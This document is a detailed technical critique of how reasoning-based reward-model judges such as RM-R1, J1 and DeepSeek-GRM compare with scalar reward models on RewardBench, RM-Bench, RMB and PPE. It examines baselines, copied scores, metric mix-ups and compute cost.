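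|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 90.9 | −4.2 | 91.4 | −3.7 |
| RM-Bench | 70.9 | 83.9 | +13.0 | 79.1 | +8.2 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 69.8 | −0.7 | 73.0 | +2.5 |
| Average | 78.8 | 81.5 | +2.7 | 81.2 | +2.4 |

The Instruct version has a slightly lower average but a more even record, with wins on two benchmarks.

On RM-Bench, the DeepSeek-distilled model beats INF-ORM by 26.2 points on mathematics, 17.3 on code, 7.9 on chat and 0.6 on safety. RM-Bench weights these four sections equally, and the overall average weights the three benchmarks equally, so mathematics and code add (26.2 + 17.3) / 12 = 3.6 points to the model's overall lead, more than the whole lead of 2.7. If the two models had tied on those two sections, INF-ORM would have led by 0.9 points overall.

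Some of RM-R1's advantage in mathematics comes from its base model. The 32B Instruct version scores 80.2% on RM-Bench mathematics and the DeepSeek-distilled version 91.8%, after reinforcement learning on nearly the same pairs. Distillation on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples had presumably made the second model much better at mathematics before it was trained as a judge. The Instruct version's 14.6-point lead is a fairer measure of what RM-R1's recipe adds, though it still includes the difference between Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

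INF-ORM narrowly beats RM-R1 on RM-Bench's easy items, 91.8% to 89.5%, but on the hard ones, where style favors the worse answer, it scores only 44.8% to RM-R1's 76.7%. This is a weakness in a reward model even if its average score is high. On this evidence, RM-R1 is the better choice for anyone who wants a reward model that isn't easily fooled by polished wrong answers, whatever the cause of the gap.

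Most of RM-R1's deficit to INF-ORM on RewardBench comes from the harder chat section, where it trails by 10.7 points (80.3 against 91.0). It is within 2.5 points on each of the other three sections. Part of INF-ORM's advantage on harder chat may come from agreement with GPT-4's preferences. *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, NVIDIA's documentation of a competing scalar model, splits the section by who labelled the pairs and compares NVIDIA's model with the 27B Skywork model, whose training data include text generated by GPT-4. The Skywork model leads by 0.8 to 2.2 points on the three subsets with human labels and by 10.8 to 19.2 on the three with GPT-4's labels. INF-ORM trained on the Skywork collection plus GPT-4o's ratings, so it could have learned the same preferences. That can't be the full explanation, because RM-R1 trained on most of the same pairs and does much worse on the section.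 Perhaps a scalar model learns a labeller's preferences from labelled pairs more readily than a judge that has to write out its criteria.

### What the 4.9% measures

In its abstract, RM-R1 claims a lead of "up to 4.9%" over models including INF-ORM and GPT-4o. The figure matches its relative lead over GPT-4o. RM-R1 averages 81.5 and GPT-4o 77.7, a gap of 3.8 points, and 3.8 / 77.7 is 4.9%. Its lead over INF-ORM is 2.7 points, or 3.4% in relative terms.

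The abstract's 4.9% is a relative gain over a general-purpose model, so a reader who takes it as the lead over the best scalar reward model will overstate that lead by almost a factor of two. The paper could have reported a larger gain by comparing RM-R1 with Claude, which the introduction lists among the beaten models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages 71.9, almost 10 points below RM-R1. The "8.7%" by which RM-R1 exceeds the best baseline on RM-Bench is a difference in points rather than a relative gain, 83.9 against 75.2 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

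GPT-4o's average also has a small problem, because it combines scores from two versions of the model. The RewardBench and RM-Bench scores come from the August 2024 version and the RMB score from the May 2024 version, but the table lists all three under the August name.

In their slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Chen, Li and colleagues reported the same 4.9% margin over a different set of baselines, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. They claimed state-of-the-art or near state-of-the-art results only among generative reward models, which is a narrower claim than the abstract's and easier to support.

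### Comparing models of similar size

| Size | Best-known scalar model near that size | Average | RM-R1, Instruct | RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8B | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.5 | 73.9 | 69.2 |
| 14–20B | InternLM2-20B-reward | 73.6 | 77.8 | 79.6 |
| 27–32B | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 73.8 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| 70B | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 78.8 | | |
| 340B | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 77.1 | | |

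The smallest Instruct version of RM-R1, at 7B, trails the scalar 8B Skywork model by 3.6 points and only ties with InternLM2-7B, an older scalar model. The 14B Instruct version, with 75% more parameters than the Skywork model, roughly equals it overall. It is 4.3 points behind on RewardBench, 6.0 ahead on RM-Bench and level on RMB.

RM-R1's advantage appears at 32B, where the scalar model of similar size, the 27B Skywork model, is weak. It scores 3.7 points lower than the 8B version, mostly because of its result on RMB (60.2 against 69.3). RM-R1-32B's lead of more than 7 points over the 27B model therefore overstates what a 32B judge gains over a good scalar model.

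Chen, Li and colleagues stress that RM-R1 beats models several times its size. A defender could argue that the baselines therefore don't need to match its size, but this argument is weaker for reward models than for other kinds of language model. It assumes that extra parameters help, as they usually do, so if a 32B judge beats a 70B scalar model, the method's true advantage must be larger than the measured one.

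The argument from size is weak here because size has done so little for scalar reward models. INF-ORM and the 8B Skywork model both start from Llama 3.1 and were trained on Skywork's data, so they are about the closest match in the table. INF-ORM has nearly nine times the parameters, and it also used GPT-4o's ratings and merged two models, but its average is only 1.3 points higher. Nemotron, at 340B, scores slightly lower than the 8B Skywork model. Beating a scalar model of 70B or 340B parameters is therefore hardly more impressive than beating one of 8B. The argument also leaves out the base model. Qwen2.5 came out after Llama 3.1, and the DeepSeek-distilled Qwen models came out later still, with much more training in mathematics.

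A better version of the defence rests on scale. RM-R1's Instruct models score higher as they get larger, from 73.9 to 77.8 to 81.2, and Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges benefit from scale in a way that scalar models don't. If this holds, a developer with a 32B or 70B base model gets more from it by training a judge, even though a scalar model is better at 7B. But the scalar models in the comparison have different bases and recipes. Only the two InternLM2 models, at 7B and 20B, come from one family at two sizes, and they score 73.9 and 73.6. Scalar models trained on Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B and 32B with RM-R1's pairs would have tested the claim directly.

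### The answer-only supervised judge

The paper's matched baseline starts from the same model as RM-R1, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and is trained to output the correct verdict directly. It averages 77.4 and the full RM-R1 averages 81.2, so reasoning and the training behind it add 3.8 points.

| Accuracy, % | Answer-only judge, 32B | RM-R1, Instruct, 32B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.9 | 91.4 | 0.5 |
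| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 79.1 | 3.7 |
| RMB | 65.9 | 73.0 | 7.1 |
| Average | 77.4 | 81.2 | 3.8 |

On RM-Bench, the Instruct version of RM-R1 beats INF-ORM by 8.2 points, but the answer-only judge already beats INF-ORM by 4.5. More than half of RM-R1's lead therefore comes from factors other than reasoning, such as the newer base model, the cleaner pairs, the extra code and mathematics, or seeing both answers at once.

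On the other two benchmarks, the answer-only judge trails INF-ORM, by 4.2 points on RewardBench and 4.6 on RMB. This leaves it 1.4 points behind on average across all the benchmarks. Reasoning adds 3.8 points, which gives RM-R1 its average lead of 2.4. These figures don't show how a scalar model built on the same base model would do.

A scalar model might do better than the answer-only judge. The 32B answer-only judge scores 65.9% on RMB, while Eurus-RM-7B, a scalar model built on a much older Mistral base, scores 68.3%. RMB alone accounts for nearly two thirds of the 3.8-point average gain. Either direct supervision on these pairs generalizes badly to RMB's scenarios, or the baseline run went poorly. The paper lists learning rates for distillation and reinforcement learning but not for the answer-only judge, so the judge's tuning is hard to assess.

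RM-R1 was also trained on 8,700 examples of reasoning from Claude and o3, while the answer-only judge was not. After this distillation and before any reinforcement learning, RM-R1 averages 79.2, so roughly half of its 3.8-point lead was already present. Reinforcement learning on the 64,000 pairs added the remaining 2.0 points, which are the paper's cleanest estimate of what reinforcement learning does for a judge that has already been trained to reason.

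Chen, Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect reinforcement learning to improve on distillation. Suppose a judge can reach its verdicts by a sound criterion or by a shortcut, such as preferring the longer answer. Let ε be the share of cases in the distillation data where the shortcut gives the wrong verdict, and δ the share in the wider set of cases that reinforcement learning covers. Distillation keeps only successful reasoning, and shortcuts fail more often in the discarded reasoning, so ε should be smaller than δ. A judge that switches from the shortcut to the sound criterion gains ε under distillation and δ under reinforcement learning. If ε is 1% and δ is 10%, the gain from switching is ten times as large under reinforcement learning.

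The proof is correct, but the advantage comes from the wider set of cases. A scalar model trained on the same 64,000 pairs would also be trained on the 10% of cases where the shortcut fails, and the Bradley-Terry loss would penalize it for each of them. The argument therefore explains why a judge distilled on a few thousand filtered examples improves with further training on many labelled pairs, but it gives no reason to expect that judge to beat a scalar model trained on all of them. In the discarded Skywork subset, for example, the shortcut of looking for the chat marker was right on every pair, so δ was zero. Reinforcement learning would have rewarded the shortcut as much as any other method would, so the only remedy was to delete the pairs.

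### The cost of a judgment

RM-R1's accuracy depends on how much the judge is allowed to write. Chen, Li and colleagues retrained the 14B DeepSeek-distilled model with output limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and accuracy rose steadily with the limit.

In an appendix on computational overhead, Chen, Li and colleagues concede that long reasoning makes judgments slower, but they argue that scheduling can avoid most of the delay when a judge helps train an assistant. Normally the assistant writes a batch of answers and the judge then scores them, so each round takes as long as the two steps combined. If the assistant starts the next batch while the judge is still scoring the current one, a round takes only as long as the slower step. When the two steps take similar amounts of time, which the researchers say is common on complex tasks, the judge adds almost no waiting time.

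The argument is about shortening the wait, and the amount of computing stays the same. If writing answers and judging them each take 60 seconds, running them side by side cuts a round from 120 seconds to 60, but the judge's hardware is still busy for the full minute. A scalar model might need a second or two for the same batch, and that hardware could spend the rest of the minute writing more answers. With overlapping batches, the assistant also writes its next answers before it has learned from the last ones. The appendix has no measurements of time, tokens or cost to show how much this matters.

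The judge's compute relative to a scalar model depends heavily on the baseline. Multiplying parameters by tokens processed gives a rough estimate. For a text of length L and reasoning of length R, the 32B judge needs about 32 × (L + R) and a 70B scalar model about 70 × L, so the judge needs less compute if its reasoning is shorter than about 1.2 times the text. In practice the threshold is lower, because writing tokens one at a time uses hardware less efficiently than reading them all at once. The judge always needs more compute than the 8B Skywork model, because reading the two answers alone takes it four times as much. The 32B Instruct judge scores 9.0 points higher than the Skywork model on RM-Bench and 3.7 higher on RMB, but 1.1 lower on RewardBench. Whether the average gain of just under 4 points justifies the extra compute depends on how many judgments the user needs.

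## What did J1 compare against?

The published version of J1 compares the judge with a scalar reward model trained from the same base model on the same training pairs, a baseline that the JudgeLRM and RM-R1 papers lack. Whitehouse and colleagues added it between the mid-2025 preprint and the ICLR 2026 version, and only at 8 billion parameters. The preprint compared J1 with EvalPlanner, an earlier Meta judge trained on the same pairs; general reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1; and a few scalar models whose scores were taken from other papers.

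### The recipe

J1 starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the published version adds a judge built on Qwen3-32B. All of them were trained on 22,000 preference pairs that no human labelled. The prompts come from WildChat, which collects real conversations with ChatGPT, and from MATH, a set of competition problems. For mathematics problems, an answer that reaches the known solution counts as better than one that doesn't.

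Chat prompts have no known solution, so the team made the worse answer by changing the question. A language model writes a new prompt that resembles the original but means something different, then answers the new prompt well. In one example, the user asks whether a table can stand between a bag on its left and a box on its right when the bag is also further right than the box. This is impossible. The model changed the statements so that an order existed (bag, box, table) and correctly answered "possible" to the new prompt. The answer is fluent and well argued but wrong for the user's question.

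J1 trains with GRPO, without distillation. It writes five judgments per pair of answers, and the basic reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. By the end of training, most versions that are given both answers write about 500 tokens before the verdict.

### EvalPlanner

EvalPlanner, which Saha, Li and colleagues presented in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, used the same pairs and model sizes as the Llama versions of J1. It also reasons before its verdict. The main difference is that it learned to do so through direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs pairs of judgments, one that reached the correct verdict and one that didn't.

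Let g be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the good judgment since the start, and b the same quantity for the bad one. The DPO loss is

loss = log(1 + exp(β(b − g))),

where β is a constant that the developer sets. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the scaled change in log-probability standing in for the score. At the start g and b are both zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, raising g to 5 and lowering b to −5 brings it down to 0.31. DPO is an offline method, because an earlier copy of the model wrote the judgments in advance. GRPO works with judgments that the current model has just written, so it can correct mistakes that appear only as training goes on.

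At 70B, J1 beats EvalPlanner by 1.7 points on PPE, 0.6 on RM-Bench, 3.4 on JudgeBench and 3.9 on FollowBenchEval, which tests whether answers satisfy several constraints at once. It trails by 0.5 on RewardBench, and its average lead is 1.8 points. The two largest leads come from the smallest tests and equal 12 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs and 8 of FollowBenchEval's 205. Only these two tests require the judge to get a pair right in both orders, so part of J1's gain may come from more consistent verdicts. The gap is wider at 8B, where J1 scores 59.2% on the Correctness half of PPE and EvalPlanner scores 52.8%.

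EvalPlanner also differs from J1 in its prompt, which asks the judge to write an evaluation plan and then carry it out. This makes little difference. Whitehouse and colleagues trained an 8B J1 with a prompt of this kind, and it averaged 62.1 over the five benchmarks, against 61.8 for the standard version. Comparing J1 with EvalPlanner is therefore a good test of online reinforcement learning against offline preference optimization. It provides no evidence about scalar models, since both systems are judges that write out their reasoning.

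### DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, two of which are built on Llama at J1's sizes, 8B and 70B. Whitehouse and colleagues treat the comparison with these as a test of two kinds of training on the same base models, and report that J1 wins by large margins on all five benchmarks. The starting models match closely at 70B but less so at 8B, because there DeepSeek started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 and J1 from the instruction-tuned version.

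The distilled models learned to solve problems, mostly in mathematics and code, without any training in comparing two answers. J1's win shows that a model learns more about judging from 22,000 examples of judging than from 800,000 examples of problem-solving. This is useful because a developer could reasonably have expected a strong problem-solver to need no further training as a judge. But J1 still beat models that weren't built for the task, as RM-R1 did when it beat GPT-4o.

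The 32B J1 beats the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 on three of the five benchmarks. On RewardBench, it scores 93.6 and DeepSeek-R1 scores 90.6.

| RewardBench, % | DeepSeek-R1 | J1, 32B | J1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3 | 96.4 | +1.1 |
| Harder chat | 83.6 | 89.5 | +5.9 |
| Safety | 86.4 | 90.5 | +4.1 |
| Reasoning | 97.4 | 98.1 | +0.7 |

J1 gains little on finding wrong proofs or bugs, which DeepSeek-R1 already does well. It gains most on trick questions and refusals. The trick questions are close to what the altered-question pairs train for, since their wrong answers look good but answer a slightly different question.

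Whitehouse and colleagues write that J1's score of 93.6 on RewardBench beats all previous methods, but their table for that benchmark contains only generative models. Two scalar reward models score higher. INF-ORM, the 70B model in RM-R1's comparison, scores 95.1, and Liu and colleagues list the 27B Skywork model at 94.1.

### Borrowed scalar scores on PPE

The preprint compares J1 with three scalar reward models on one benchmark, PPE. They are ArmoRM (8B), Skywork (27B), and DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, which Liu and colleagues built on Gemma 2 and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. None of the three was trained on J1's training pairs. In the table below, the Preference scores marked "about" are calculated from the other two columns, because PPE's two halves count equally.

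| PPE accuracy, % | Training pairs | Preference | Correctness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B (scalar) | 1,000,000 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 60.9 |
| Skywork, 27B (scalar) | 80,000 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM, 27B (scalar) | 237,000 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 67.5 |
| J1, 8B | 22,000 | about 60.4 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained as a judge | none | about 65.9 | 65.7 | 65.8 |
| J1, 70B | 22,000 | 66.3 | 72.9 | 69.6 |

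The Skywork scores are the ones Liu and colleagues print. Whitehouse and colleagues give the model 54.7 on Correctness, and J1-8B beats either figure.

The preprint's abstract claims that J1 beats all existing 8B models, but in the table ArmoRM, also an 8B model, scores 1.1 points higher, with most of the gap on Correctness. ArmoRM is older and built on Llama 3, so J1 also had the newer base. Whitehouse and colleagues dropped the claim from the published abstract, which now claims state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks. Their conclusion still says that J1 beats "all baselines at their respective sizes", which isn't true at 8B because ArmoRM is one of the baselines.

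The 70B J1 beats the 27B BTRM by 2.1 points on average, entirely because of its 6.2-point lead on Correctness. The BTRM leads by 2.0 points on Preference, the half made of human votes. On these numbers, a developer who wants to predict which answer people will like would pick the scalar model, which would also be much cheaper to run.

### What training added to the 70B model

With a suitable prompt and no training as a judge, Llama-3.3-70B averages 65.8 on PPE, 4.9 points above ArmoRM and 1.7 below the BTRM. Reinforcement learning raised its average to 69.6, so about four fifths of J1-70B's margin over chance existed before any training on preference pairs. In a table that lists only J1-70B and the scalar models, the whole margin appears to come from J1.

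The 3.8-point average gain came almost entirely from Correctness, which rose by 7.2 points, while Preference rose by about 0.4. This makes sense because every pair contains an answer that is wrong for the question as asked. J1 therefore had little opportunity to learn which of two adequate answers people prefer.

The Correctness half has five parts: MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions that code can check).

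| PPE Correctness, % | Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | J1, 70B | DeepSeek-BTRM, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 72.1 | 79.0 | 68.8 |
| MATH | 73.1 | 86.0 | 73.2 |
| GPQA | 61.2 | 65.9 | 56.8 |
| MBPP-Plus | 59.6 | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| IFEval | 62.3 | 67.3 | 66.0 |

Training helped on all five tests, and most on MATH, where J1 gained 12.9 points. J1 trained on problems from the same collection, so that figure probably overstates its gain on other kinds of mathematics. On the two knowledge-heavy tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the untrained Llama already beat the BTRM by 3 to 4 points, and a 70B base model can be expected to know more than a 27B one. The BTRM still leads by 2.8 points on code. J1-70B's win over the BTRM therefore comes partly from the larger model's knowledge and partly from J1's training. Testing whether the reasoning contributed anything would require a 70B scalar model trained on the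 same 22,000 pairs.

Similarly, the newer 32B judge's base model, Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on, scores 66.5 on Correctness before any judge training, about the same as the BTRM's 66.7. J1's training raises the score to 76.8. This judge has no scalar reward model counterpart either.

### The matched scalar model

As a counterpart to the 8B judge, Whitehouse and colleagues trained a scalar reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on J1's data with the Bradley-Terry loss. They reported the result in an appendix.

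| Accuracy, % | Matched scalar model, 8B | J1, 8B | J1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | 57.5 | 59.8 | +2.3 |
| RewardBench | 82.6 | 85.7 | +3.1 |
| RM-Bench | 74.0 | 73.4 | −0.6 |
| JudgeBench | 51.1 | 58.5 | +7.4 |
| FollowBenchEval | 67.8 | 68.8 | +1.0 |
| Average | 66.6 | 69.2 | +2.6 |

This table swaps the printed table's JudgeBench and RM-Bench headings, which can't be right. J1-8B scores 73.4 on RM-Bench in the paper's other tables, and it can't average 73.4% on JudgeBench, where it gets 63.1% of pairs right in one order and 51.4% in the other. Whitehouse and colleagues write that J1's biggest improvement comes on RM-Bench, but the mistake seems to have carried over into the text. With the headings corrected, the scalar model wins on RM-Bench and the big improvement is on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval scores here also use ordinary accuracy, so they look much higher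 than the 42.0 and 48.3 J1 gets under the both-orders rule. Ordinary accuracy is the fairer choice for a comparison with a scalar model.

J1 wins this comparison on average and on four of the five benchmarks. This is the paper's best evidence that reinforcement-learned reasoning adds something the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't, because the base model, size and pairs are the same. The evidence has three limitations.

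J1's average lead over the scalar model depends heavily on JudgeBench, where the scalar model scores at chance. Without that benchmark, the average lead falls to about 1.5 points. On FollowBenchEval, J1 leads by two pairs out of 205.

When Whitehouse and colleagues added a penalty for wrong verdicts to J1's training, its five-benchmark average under the stricter rule fell from 61.8 to 60.4, and FollowBenchEval fell from 48.3 to 42.0. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so this penalty should change almost nothing. If two nearly equivalent recipes can end up 1.4 points apart, a lead of 2.6 points over a different method is encouraging but not secure.

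Judging by the paper, the tuning was also unequal. For J1-8B, the team tried several strengths for the penalty on drifting from the starting model and kept the one with the best accuracy on development data. They also compared reward schemes, prompts and output formats. The appendix on training settings covers only J1, so it is unclear whether they tried more than one learning rate for the scalar model.

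RM-R1's table includes an 8B Skywork model with the same size and base family as the matched scalar model but trained on Skywork's pairs, so comparing the two gives a sense of how much the pairs matter. The Skywork model scores 92.5 on RewardBench, ten points above the matched model and nearly seven above J1-8B. Some of that lead may come from contamination, as Chen, Li and colleagues suspected. On RM-Bench the Skywork model scores 70.1, below the matched model's 74.0, which is also higher than the 70B INF-ORM's score. Changing the pairs therefore moved a scalar model's score by ten points on RewardBench and four on RM-Bench, while replacing the scalar method with J1's raised the score by 3.1 on RewardBench and lowered it by 0.6 on RM-Bench. J1-8B's good result on RM-Bench seems to come from the synthetic pairs, since a scalar model trained on them does just as well.

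### Judging one answer at a time

The pointwise version of J1 takes one answer at a time, as a scalar model does, and ends its output with a score from 0 to 10. The labels record which answer is better but contain no scores, so Whitehouse and colleagues have the model score the two answers separately and reward it when the better one gets the higher score. The Bradley-Terry loss uses the same preference labels.

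With a single judgment per answer, the 70B pointwise J1 scores 65.0 on PPE Correctness, a little below the BTRM's 66.7 and well below the pairwise J1's 72.9. Ties are a large part of the problem. Most answers get a score between 8 and 10, so two answers often get the same score and neither is preferred, which seldom happens with a scalar model.

Averaging 32 sampled scores per answer breaks many of the ties, because two answers that both scored 8 can average 8.2 and 7.9. The pointwise J1 then reaches 74.8, higher than the pairwise version with 32 votes (73.7). On MBPP-Plus it goes from 60.7 to 81.9. But the pointwise judge typically writes 300 to 400 tokens per score, so 32 scores for each of two answers take about 19,000 to 26,000 tokens per comparison, while the scalar model reads each answer once. On this benchmark, a 70B judge given the same input as a scalar model and one sample per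 answer does no better than a 27B scalar model trained with a different recipe, but it wins when it generates thousands of times more output per pair.

### Does winning with less data make the result stronger?

Whitehouse and colleagues argue that J1 does better than other reinforcement-learned judges "with significantly less data", and the training-pair column in the PPE comparison supports the same argument against scalar models. J1 used 22,000 pairs, none labelled by humans, which is a tenth as many as the BTRM used and a forty-fifth as many as ArmoRM used. On this argument, the mismatch in data puts J1 at a disadvantage, so a win counts for more than it would with equal data.

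The argument is weak for J1-70B because the number of pairs isn't the main difference between the models. The untrained Llama had already beaten ArmoRM without any pairs. At 8B, where the sizes are equal, J1 didn't win on PPE but came within 1.1 points of a model trained on 45 times as many pairs. That is respectable, but a developer can collect a million pairs once and reuse them, while J1 has to write out its reasoning for every judgment.

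Synthetic pairs aren't obviously a handicap either, because human labels are noisy and J1's labels are mostly right by construction. The matched scalar model scored 74.0 on RM-Bench, which suggests that clean pairs can help a scalar model about as much as they help a judge.

The small data set may even have favored J1 in its one matched test. A judge starts training with some ability to compare answers, since the untrained 8B Llama already gets about 54% on PPE Correctness. A scalar model starts with an untrained output layer and has to learn from the pairs how to turn the language model's representations into a score. The judge's advantage would probably matter most with few pairs and shrink as their number grows. Training J1 and the matched scalar model on 22,000, 100,000 and 500,000 pairs would test this. If the gap stayed at 2.6 points or grew, that would support J1's method much more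 strongly than any comparison with ArmoRM or the BTRM could.

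## How reliable are the baseline scores printed in these papers?

Few teams rerun every baseline. Liu and colleagues list nine public models in their main table as "reported results", and Whitehouse and colleagues put a dagger beside the scores they took from other papers. Copying scores saves compute and does no harm if every source used the same metric, prompt and test items. In these papers the sources often differed, and this sometimes changed scores by more than the judges' claimed leads.

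### One scalar model, several sets of scores

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B is a scalar baseline for DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and J1. Its makers published new scores for it in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the paper on its successors.

| Skywork 27B, % | Liu and colleagues | Whitehouse and colleagues | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 94.1 | | 93.8 |
| PPE Preference | 56.6 | 56.6 | 60.3 |
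| PPE Correctness | 56.6 | 54.7 | 60.1 |
| RMB | 60.2 | | 69.5 |

The two older Correctness figures, 56.6 and 54.7, both come from Frick and colleagues, who measured Correctness in more than one way. Pairwise accuracy is how often the reward model prefers the correct answer when given one correct and one incorrect answer. The Skywork model's accuracies on the five parts average 56.6%. The best-of-K score reflects how often the reward model's favorite from a sample of up to 32 answers is correct. On that measure the Skywork model gets 55.0, 46.2, 44.7, 69.1 and 58.3, an average of 54.7. The J1 paper reports the same five numbers.

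The mix-up explains why the Skywork model appears to do worse than guessing on MATH (46.2) and GPQA (44.7). Guessing scores 50% on pairs, but in a best-of-K test it scores the share of sampled answers that are correct, such as 30% if three in ten are right. A rule that favors longer answers gets 34.9 on the MATH part.

The same J1 table lists pairwise accuracies for ArmoRM, so its scores for the two scalar models, ArmoRM and the Skywork model, are on different scales. The difference can be large. On MATH, ArmoRM gets 71 by pairwise accuracy and 50.8 by best-of-K. J1-8B appears to beat the Skywork model by 23.8 points on MATH, but the pairwise figures give a lead of about 7. On code, it appears to trail by 16 points, but the true deficit is about 6. Overall, the error slightly favors J1-8B, whose lead over the Skywork model on all of PPE shrinks from 4.2 points to 3.2 with the right metric.

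The makers' own scores are higher still, and the original PPE scores look odd. On human votes, the Skywork model came last of 29 entries, below even the rule that favors longer answers (56.6 against 59.8). Yet when Frick and colleagues used each entry's verdicts to rank the 20 assistants in the data, the Skywork model's ranking matched the human one almost as well as GPT-4o's did (rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.96). Random noise in the scores would produce this pattern, because it spoils individual verdicts but averages out over hundreds of votes per assistant. One possible cause is a wrong chat template (the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins), since a scalar model can give erratic scores when its input is in an unfamiliar format.

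On RMB the gap is 9.3 points. Confusing the model's two releases can't explain it, because the later release scores 69.4. A different template or a different way of averaging RMB's four parts could. The model's makers know the correct input format. They also had less reason to overstate the old model's score than one might expect, since the paper was meant to show that the new models beat it.

If the new scores are right, the old ones considerably overstated the judges' advantage. In Liu and colleagues' table, the Skywork model has the lowest average, 66.9. The four scores from its makers average 70.9, which is above DeepSeek-GRM's 69.9 with one judgment and almost equal to its 71.0 with 32 votes. RM-R1's table has the same RMB score for the Skywork model, 60.2. Replacing it with 69.5 raises the model's average there from 73.8 to 76.9 and cuts the best RM-R1 model's lead over it from 7.7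 points to 4.6. These recalculations change only the Skywork row, and other scalar baselines might also rise if someone scored them again.

### Prompts and samples for the large general-purpose models

Frick and colleagues tested general-purpose models with two judging prompts, one from the AlpacaEval benchmark and one from Arena-Hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages 58.8% on Correctness and 65.3% on Preference with the AlpacaEval prompt, and 68.4% and 67.3% with the Arena-Hard prompt. Liu and colleagues printed the AlpacaEval scores. With the Arena-Hard scores, Claude's average in their table would rise from 69.7 to 72.6, above DeepSeek-GRM's 71.0 with 32 votes, so the choice of prompt favored DeepSeek-GRM. The Arena-Hard prompt isn't always better, though. Llama 3.1 70B gains 4 points from it on Correctness but loses 1 on Preference.

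DeepSeek-R1's reported RewardBench scores differ by 5.7 points. Liu and colleagues got 84.9, testing it on only 300 of the benchmark's pairs to save time and money. Whitehouse and colleagues report 90.6.

| DeepSeek-R1 on RewardBench, % | Liu and colleagues | Whitehouse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.1 | 95.3 |
| Harder chat | 73.7 | 83.6 |
| Safety | 73.3 | 86.4 |
| Reasoning | 95.6 | 97.4 |

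With 300 pairs, the standard error is about 2 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 5.7 points. The two teams probably also used different prompts. Liu and colleagues concluded that long chains of reasoning do little for general reward modeling because DeepSeek-R1, with the lower score, did worse than a smaller model with shorter outputs. With a score of 90.6, DeepSeek-R1 would have beaten DeepSeek-GRM with 32 votes (88.5) on RewardBench.

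Copying can also lower a judge's reported score. In their main table, Liu and colleagues give DeepSeek-GRM 69.0 on RMB with 32 votes, the same as its score with one judgment. Their detailed table has 69.7, and only 69.7 fits the printed average of 71.0. *Skywork-Reward-V2* repeats the 69.0. It also lists the 32-vote scores under DeepSeek-GRM-27B without mentioning the votes, so a reader who mistakes them for single-judgment scores will overrate the judge by about a point on average.

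### Totals that don't match their parts

Liu and colleagues' own scalar model, DeepSeek-BTRM, has the same base model as DeepSeek-GRM, so it is a more informative baseline than any copied one. However, its RewardBench total, which should be the average of the four sections, is doubtful.

| RewardBench, % | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average of the four | Printed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
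| DeepSeek-BTRM | 96.7 | 86.2 | 75.7 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-PairRM | 95.5 | 86.8 | 52.3 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 87.1 |

The BTRM and the PairRM have each other's totals, so either the totals or the section scores were swapped. If the totals are wrong, correcting them raises the BTRM's average over RewardBench, RMB and the two halves of PPE from 68.6 to 70.0. It would then be 0.1 points ahead of DeepSeek-GRM's single judgment instead of 1.2 behind, so the error favors the judge. If the section scores are wrong, the printed comparison stands. The RMB results are weak evidence that the section scores are wrong, because the BTRM does slightly worse there than the PairRM on harmlessness, which fits the lower safety score.

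The section scores for CLoud, a semi-scalar baseline, are also wrong, since they repeat those of another baseline and don't average to CLoud's total of 82.0. This error doesn't affect the ranking, because the main comparison uses only the total.

### How one benchmark can decide an average

Even with correct scores, an equally weighted average over benchmarks can depend mostly on one of them, because benchmarks where models' scores vary more have more influence. Most models score near chance on a very hard benchmark and near 100% on a very easy one, so their scores vary little. Excluding results with voting, the models' scores in Liu and colleagues' table span 10 points on PPE Correctness and 17 on RMB, so RMB can move a model's average further.

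| Accuracy, % | DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | DeepSeek-BTRM (scalar) | Judge's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 81.7 | +4.3 |
| PPE Preference | 64.7 | 68.3 | −3.6 |
| PPE Correctness | 59.8 | 66.7 | −6.9 |
| RMB | 69.0 | 57.9 | +11.1 |
| Average | 69.9 | 68.6 | +1.2 |

Without RMB, the scalar model (BTRM) leads by 2.1 points. The judge's advantage on RMB comes entirely from the harmlessness half, where the BTRM scores 51.0% on pairs, about the same as guessing, and the judge scores 76.1%. On the helpfulness half, the BTRM is ahead on both the pairs and the best-of-N items. If the two had tied on harmlessness, the BTRM would have led the overall average by 1.8 points.

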